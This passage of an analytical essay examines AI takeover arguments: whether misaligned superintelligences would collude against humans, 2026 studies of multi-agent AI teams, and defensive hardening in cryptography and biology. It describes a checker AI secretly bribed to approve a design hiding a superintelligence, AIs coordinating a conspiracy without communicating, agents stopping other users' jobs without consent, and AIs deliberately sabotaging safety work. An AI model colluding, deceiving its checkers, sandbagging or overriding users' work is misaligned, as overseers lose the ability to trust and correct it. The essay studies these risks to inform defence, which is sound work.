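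Item 35 applies this to people who try to play AIs against each other. In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs nanotechnology and another checks the design for its human operators. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a good reason to approve. The designer could also hide a new superintelligence in the design, built to divide the universe between them. The operators would see only that both AIs said the design was safe.

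In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger guesses that there won't be many different AGIs before one of them can destroy the world, but he thinks that having many would barely lower the risk. He expects at least one early AGI to be able to kill everyone by itself. The others would have no reason to stop it unless they valued human survival, and they might help it because killing humans would leave them with fewer competitors and threats. If no AGI could kill everyone alone, he expects several to do it together.

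Both arguments assume that the AIs don't care about people. If one of the twenty does care and is about as strong as each of the others, they have to fight it or bargain with it, and it would want people kept alive. People wouldn't need to read the AIs' code themselves, because the AI representing them could do it. Even a twentieth of the resources would be far more than humanity needs to survive. So having many AIs could help a great deal if developers align some of them and fail with others.

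Having many AI systems helps much less if every developer uses the same methods and gets the same result. If each of twenty AIs independently has a 10 percent chance of being loyal enough to report a conspiracy, the chance that none would report it is only 12 percent. If they all have the same flaws, so that either all are loyal or none are, that chance rises to 90 percent.

Even entirely selfish AIs might have reason to leave people a share. If twenty AIs divide everything equally, each gets a twentieth, and if they include humanity as an equal partner, each gets a twenty-first. Excluding people therefore gives each AI only 5 percent more. If people could reliably threaten to destroy more than about 5 percent of what the AIs would otherwise share, the AIs would do better to include them. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that people couldn't carry out any such threat against twenty superintelligences,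 and that the AIs couldn't trust people to keep an agreement.

Bensinger's claim that other AGIs might help the killer is also doubtful. An AI that seized all of humanity's resources would be a more dangerous rival than humanity had been. Continuations' *A Dark Forest of ASIs* argues that, for this reason, superintelligences might deter each other from seeking domination. The title refers to a science fiction trilogy in which civilisations hide because more advanced ones would destroy them. A superintelligence might likewise avoid accumulating enough resources to attract attention. This could protect people from open conquest, but AIs that fear only each other could still agree on a plan that would kill humans without endangering any of the AIs.

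In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano disputes the step about reading code. He argues that early powerful AIs will probably be so messy that they can understand their own or each other's code only by watching how it behaves, with much the same tools that people use. His view is supported by the fact that present AIs consist of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. To make a deal, each AI also has to know that the other is really running the program it showed and has no hidden copies with different instructions. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky may be right about the long run, but that Yudkowsky has no evidence that reading code matters for early cooperation between AIs.

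He also thinks item 35 requires both that the AIs will want to cooperate and that developers can't train them to compete. Developers could keep training an AI checker until it finds good objections to other AIs' proposals, whether or not it has any incentive to do so. This works as long as the training rewards finding real faults and the checker doesn't behave differently when the stakes are high.

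A defender of item 34 can drop the part about code. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs could form a conspiracy without discussing it, because each could predict that the others would join. It compares them to two criminals who have agreed to say they were at a café and are then questioned separately by the police. If the criminals know each other well enough, they will invent the same details.

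That is a good reason not to rely on cutting the AIs' communication lines. But agreeing on an alibi is easier than agreeing on when to overthrow humanity and how to divide the gains, and an AI that guessed wrong would expose itself. I think items 34 and 35 are convincing if all the superintelligences are misaligned and understand each other far better than people understand any of them. They have little bearing on a world in which some are aligned, or on the period before the AIs are that capable.

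### How today's agents behave in groups

Two recent studies tested how AI agents behave in groups. Both are relevant to whether many individually well-behaved AIs would make a reliable defence, though neither involved a takeover attempt.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the study covered five such models. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The task was designed so that no program could meet both targets, which forced the agents to choose between saving lives and staying within budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had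 sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach the first target would cost $108,000, already more than the $100,000 budget.

Teams usually made worse choices than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How a model behaved on its own, or even in a team on a different task, was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

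The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, but for less of the gap in the news task.

Group chats and peer review between agents didn't reliably help. The best results came when the manager wrote a safety document and put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change anybody's work. This is a difficulty for the idea of a defence with nobody in charge, because if aligned AIs ignore a danger that isn't part of their job, somebody may have to make it one agent's job and give that agent power over the others.

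The agents in a Srinivasan team had a common goal, but those in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) served different users and had to share something, which is closer to a multipolar world. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family. They compared a single coordinator that served all the users with teams in which each user had a separate agent.

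In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, teams whose agents could send messages achieved 30 percent, and teams without messages achieved 7 percent. Larger teams had more inactive agents. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

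Some agents also interfered with each other. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall.

Another setting was a fully booked clinic that had to fit in urgent patients, whose details sometimes arrived in several calls. In those cases, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70 percent of the time and the coordinator 85 percent. For 80 percent of the patients the teams failed, some agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still didn't get an appointment in time. A defence against rogue AI could fail in the same way if several companies each had part of the evidence and nobody acted on it.

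Simple changes often fixed these problems. Clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success across all the clinic scenarios from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84 percent. Adding a team lead helped with the computing budget, though less in the largest teams. Paliskara and colleagues warn that different settings needed different remedies, and that systems that arise on their own may not have a lead or good instructions.

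These results are only weak evidence about superintelligences. The agents were doing office work and programming, nobody was attacking them, and each test covered a single task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and both studies used AI judges to classify some of the behaviour. More capable AIs might learn to coordinate much better, and item 34 assumes that they will.

Agents that coordinate too poorly to share a computing budget would struggle both to stop a secret coup and to organise one. Groups of agents can still do harm, though. Paliskara and colleagues mention an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and another in which a swarm of agents hijacked a public wiki. But those agents shared a goal, whereas the superintelligences in items 34 and 35 would have to cooperate despite having different goals.

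## Hardening the world step by step

Defenders only have to be ready for the next AI before it spreads, not for every AI that anyone will ever build. A company that builds a new AI usually has a few months before others catch up. During that time it can use the AI, or lend it to other people, to fix the weaknesses that an AI of that strength could exploit. When careless or hostile people get an equally strong AI, they find less to attack. The work starts again when somebody builds a stronger one. If this goes well, people make the world safer gradually, and nobody ever has to stop all the other developers at once.

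### Keeping ahead of the careless

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published an early version of the idea in *Racing through a minefield* (2022). He compares AI developers to people racing across a minefield in which a single mine could kill all of them. Running too fast sets off a mine, but if the careful runners go too slowly, the careless ones will be in front. He hopes that the cautious developers together will always be strong enough to contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying a dangerous AI or by keeping that AI from doing much harm.

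Karnofsky therefore wants cautious developers to keep building AI. Once they are confident that a system is safe, he wants them to deploy it urgently, for example to find security holes or to compete with misaligned AIs for money and allies. He also wants governments to look for dangerous projects and perhaps interfere with them, so hardening is only part of his plan.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes the race as one between two feedback loops. In one, AIs help researchers build more capable AIs. In the other, AIs that are still safe to use help people align the next generation, judge how dangerous it is, and hold it back if necessary. If AI labour speeds up only the work on capabilities, people soon have AIs they can't control. Carlsmith wants enough AI labour to go into safety for it to keep pace with capabilities, and wants developers to slow down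 when it doesn't.

Much of this labour would go into alignment research, but some would go into hardening. AIs could prove that important code is secure, watch for rogue AIs on the internet, and help develop cheap medical tests and vaccines. Carlsmith thinks the world can become much safer through what he calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", a very large number of such actions by many different people and AIs, none of which is decisive.

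The best time for this work is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AIs are capable enough to help enormously but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. In item 7, Yudkowsky comes close to denying that such a period exists. Carlsmith isn't sure it does, and he worries that developers might pass through it too quickly to get much done. If people can slow AI down only for a limited time, he suggests using that time in the sweet spot. But he grants that anyone who promises to race to the edge of danger and slow down only at the last moment deserves some scepticism.

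Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more hopeful about how much defence can achieve. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) replies to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which an AI kills almost everybody in 2030. He objects that the leading AI in the story gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though people can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories, the second strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings.

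### How quickly repairs have to happen

Suppose a new AI reveals a weakness that many systems share, and their owners fix half of the remaining systems in every period of a certain length:

> share still open = (1/2)^(lag / time to fix half)

The lag is how long it takes attackers to get an equally capable AI. Downloadable models have recently been about three months behind the leaders on general tests and 6–7 months behind on hacking. With those lags, attackers would find this much still open:

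| Time to fix half | Attackers 3 months behind | Attackers 6.5 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| A month and a half | 25% | 5% |
| 3 months | 50% | 22% |
| 11 months | 83% | 66% |

Under this formula, doubling the speed of repairs helps as much as doubling the lead. That is encouraging, because defenders can speed up their own repairs without anyone's permission, while a longer lead requires someone to slow the followers down.

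The bottom row is a rough guess at how quickly people replace cryptography. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations with critical systems or high-value data to finish the most important replacements by January 1, 2031 (Hurst 2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*). If they replaced 95 percent of these systems in the four years that remain, fixing the same share of the unfixed systems each month, the number left would halve about every 11 months.

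Real owners don't keep to a steady rate, and some never finish. Hurst's example is DNSSEC, which lets a computer check that the internet address it received for a website is genuine. The American government told its agencies to adopt it by December 2009. Nearly seventeen years later, a public scan still shows federal websites without it.

The importance of the systems left vulnerable depends on what an attacker needs. If 5 percent of systems are vulnerable and an attack requires three particular ones, the chance that all three are vulnerable is 1 in 8,000. If any one of twenty would do, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 64 percent. A rogue AI that only needs computers to run copies of itself can choose among millions.

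A patch can also put people who haven't installed it yet at greater risk, because attackers can use it to find the flaw, as in GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox.

### Cryptography in 2026

Cryptographers have recently faced repairs at both ends of this range. The easier case was HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or software update comes from the right sender. HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher, working with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, found a much better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. Breaking the smallest version now takes about 2^38 steps instead of 2^64, a reduction by a factor of some 67 million. The larger versions are still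 impractical to break.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in September. Nobody had to replace HAWK because it had not been deployed.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that the world is already moving to new algorithms, so there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking them. The defenders' AI found the flaw before anyone relied on the product, which is how hardening should ideally work.

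Even here, people were slower than the AI. Mythos Preview needed about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was right. Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code, but scarce human experts have to examine subtler results. Attackers can ignore any result that doesn't give them a working attack.

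The harder case became public on December 5, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had told the American government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and they say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new post-quantum standards.

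Three American agencies had already said on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Eight large technology companies endorsed the advice the same day.

The replacement dates are years apart:

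- Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.
- Google has set itself a target of 2029, as Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports.
- American federal agencies have until 2030 for exchanging keys and 2031 for signatures, and the standards agency NIST won't disallow the old methods until after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

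If another developer is 6.5 months behind, it could find the same weaknesses by the middle of 2027. The two companies would just about be ready by then, but the federal government would have years of work left. The gap could be longer, because both companies used unreleased models and the lags were measured between released ones. It could also be shorter, since two companies have already made such discoveries independently. It is also unclear how much an attacker would gain. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that nobody has said whether the discoveries break any algorithm or only weaken the assumptions behind it.

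Keeping the details secret slows attackers down, but it also makes defence harder. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, the people who know are sworn to secrecy. Other experts have to guess. Hurst says the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's advice as a sign that some widely used elliptic-curve methods are broken or much weaker than people thought, while Hurst read the same list with less confidence. Without the details, a hospital that can afford to replace only half of its systems next year may not know which ones to replace first.

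Some of the damage also can't be undone. Anyone who recorded encrypted traffic this year can decrypt it later, no matter what either end of the connection has installed since. And adding a new root certificate, which computers use to decide which websites to trust, doesn't protect a computer that still trusts the old one if an attacker can forge certificates under it.

### Lending the strongest tools to defenders

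In software, AI companies are trying to give defenders a head start by restricting who can use their best models. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the company tried it on. In November, Anthropic released its latest model under two names, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI also decided to limit its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

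This head start lasts only until somebody else offers an equally capable model without the restrictions. Downloadable models took about six months to nearly match Mythos Preview at hacking. If defenders fixed half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months, a quarter were still unpatched by then.

They probably haven't been that quick. By July, Anthropic was writing that language models find so many bugs that people struggle to sort, confirm and repair them. In August, Anthropic, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks and a "limited window" to strengthen their defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies also wrote that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some of them sell AI to defenders,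 so they have a reason to sound urgent, but the bottleneck they describe is real. An attacker can use a bug as soon as an AI finds it, while a defender has to write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything and persuade everybody to install it.

Buterin thinks this disadvantage is temporary. If developers have bug-finding AIs too, they can run them on each program before releasing it, leaving nothing for the attackers' AIs to find. He expects bugs to survive in software that isn't critical for security and in programs that people can't specify exactly. He doesn't think either exception applies to whether an attacker can take control of "the thing keeping us alive".

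That is plausible for a new program with a careful developer. But the world also runs on old equipment, some of which nobody can update. Hurst advises buyers to ask how to change the algorithm a device uses to check its own software. If someone has to replace the circuit board, the repair will take as long as buying a new device.

### Air filters against a superintelligence

Slow repairs could cost the most lives in biology. In *AI 2027*, the AI releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens in major cities and later triggers them with a chemical spray. In response, Buterin proposes defenses that would work even against unknown pathogens. Filters and ultraviolet light would clean the air, and sensors would detect unfamiliar viruses. People would learn within hours that they were infected, and treatments would strengthen their immune systems in advance.

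He roughly estimates that cleaner air would cut transmission fourfold, early warning threefold and better immunity 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 other people if none of them is immune, so this would be just about enough to stop even measles.

This requires the filters and lamps to be nearly everywhere. If they cover only half of the places where people infect each other, the fourfold reduction shrinks to 1.6-fold and the total reduction to about sevenfold. Each case of measles would then cause about two more, so the disease would keep spreading.

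Coverage takes time because every lamp has to be manufactured and installed, whereas a software fix can be copied for free. If builders could equip a tenth of the world's buildings each year, they would reach about 5 percent before a follower 6.5 months behind caught up. Buterin agrees that such a programme looks unrealistic today, but replies that *AI 2027* isn't about today's world and that an economy capable of building nanobots could install lamps very quickly.

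The reply works against that scenario, in which industry grows explosively for some time before the attack. It is much weaker if an AI can design a pathogen before any AI can run a construction boom. A plague needs knowledge and a small laboratory rather than the factories, materials and building permits that a boom needs. Carlsmith similarly worries that AIs may learn to speed up capabilities research much sooner than they learn to help with safety.

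Buterin also sets three conditions: the leading AI must not already control the authorities who run the physical defences everywhere, be able to hack all those defences at once, or have persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves. Unlike a ceiling lamp, a worldwide network of virus sensors isn't hard to hack, so the biological defences depend partly on the software repairs. His measures don't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or tiny killer drones, though he thinks people could defend against those by other means.

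### Unknown attacks and stronger minds

Since an attacker may need only one undefended way of killing everyone, defenders could fix nearly every weakness and still lose. Buterin replies that defences can be useful well before they are complete. If an AI already holds a powerful position, even a good chance that its attack would partly fail may be enough to deter it. That is a reasonable hope if the AI has a lot to lose. An AI that expects its developer to shut it down next week has less reason to wait, and so does a group of people who simply want to kill everybody.

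Unknown attacks are harder to defend against, because people harden the world against attacks they or their AIs can think of, and a more capable AI may think of others. HAWK looked sound to human experts for two years. The replacements that people are now rushing to install have also become slightly less reassuring. In November, in work unrelated to the secret discoveries, Anthropic published a result that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards without breaking them. According to Otto, the company is "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run.

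Buterin answers that defenders will have strong AIs too. In his example, a person facing a superintelligent persuader would have help from an analyser that is only slightly less intelligent. This helps if a slightly weaker AI can recognise what a stronger one is doing, which seems more likely for a scam than for a new branch of physics. Carlsmith doesn't expect precautions alone to hold up to superintelligence. He thinks AIs will at some point be able to disempower humanity if they choose to, and people will then have to rely on the AIs' motives. Hardening can delay this "spicy zone", as he calls it, but somebody still has to solve alignment well enough before it arrives.

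A hostile AI could also sabotage the hardening. Carlsmith worries that misaligned AIs will do safety work badly on purpose while doing other work well, and that people won't notice. For example, an AI that repairs a power company's software could leave a hole to use later. Such sabotage is easier to detect in hardening than in alignment research, because people can test a filter and can sometimes prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind.

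### Who provides the time

All of this requires defenders to get each generation of AI first. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that humanity's survival depends on everybody's margin of safety, and that one company's progress doesn't widen the margins of the others. Karnofsky similarly thought the situation would be nerve-wracking even if making an AI safe took only about 10 percent more effort, because so many developers might not bother.

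Buterin, however, wants the technology to spread. He thinks defence is hopeless when one actor gets far ahead of everybody else, so he is wary of treating open-weight models as a threat and of the US racing to beat China. But open-weight models also let attackers catch up. Both concerns can be met if many defenders get each new model at about the same time and attackers get it much later. Restricted access is meant to achieve this, but it lets one company decide who counts as a defender.

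The leaders can't easily give defenders more time by slowing down on their own. If Anthropic waits three months before building its next model, defenders have longer to fix the weaknesses the current one found, but followers keep catching up to the current one. A rule that also slowed the followers would give defenders much more time. Suppose half of the world's weak systems get fixed every 11 months. With a lead of 6.5 months, 66 percent are still open when attackers arrive. Adding a two-year halt to that lead would cut the figure to 15 percent. Scher and colleagues think a joint American and Chinese pause could last about two years even without global enforcement.

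Better security does make it harder to deter dangerous projects by sabotage. Carlsmith notes in passing that some of that sabotage relies on cyberattacks, which would stop working if everybody's computers were secure.

### When repairs are permanent

Hardening removes item 6 if the repairs last and people finish them in time. A sound proof that a program is secure remains valid when attackers get cleverer, provided the proof covers everything that matters. An air filter catches a virus that nobody has invented yet. If defences like these blocked every route to destroying the world before anyone had an AI that could exploit it, the number of people with powerful AIs would hardly matter, and nobody would need to stop them. Incomplete defences would also be enough if the remaining chance of a successful attack fell faster than the number of capable actors grew.

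If each stronger AI finds weaknesses that the last one missed, defenders face a new deadline with every generation. Suppose they hold attackers to a 5 percent chance of destroying the world each time. Humanity then has a 60 percent chance of surviving ten generations, and its chances keep falling after that. If the attackers' chance starts at 5 percent but halves with each generation, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving however long the race goes on.

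The cases from 2026 don't yet show that kind of decline. HAWK's flaw took almost no effort to fix because nobody was using HAWK. The internet's cryptography needs a single very large replacement, which could keep it secure for a long time if the new mathematics holds. In ordinary software, defenders have to race attackers repeatedly, at least until developers can remove the flaws before release. Attackers have been about six months behind. In biology, the most durable defences take years to install, so that is where defenders most need somebody to slow AI down. Buterin favours slowing it down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He considers superintelligence less risky if it arrives in ten years rather than three, and less risky still in thirty.
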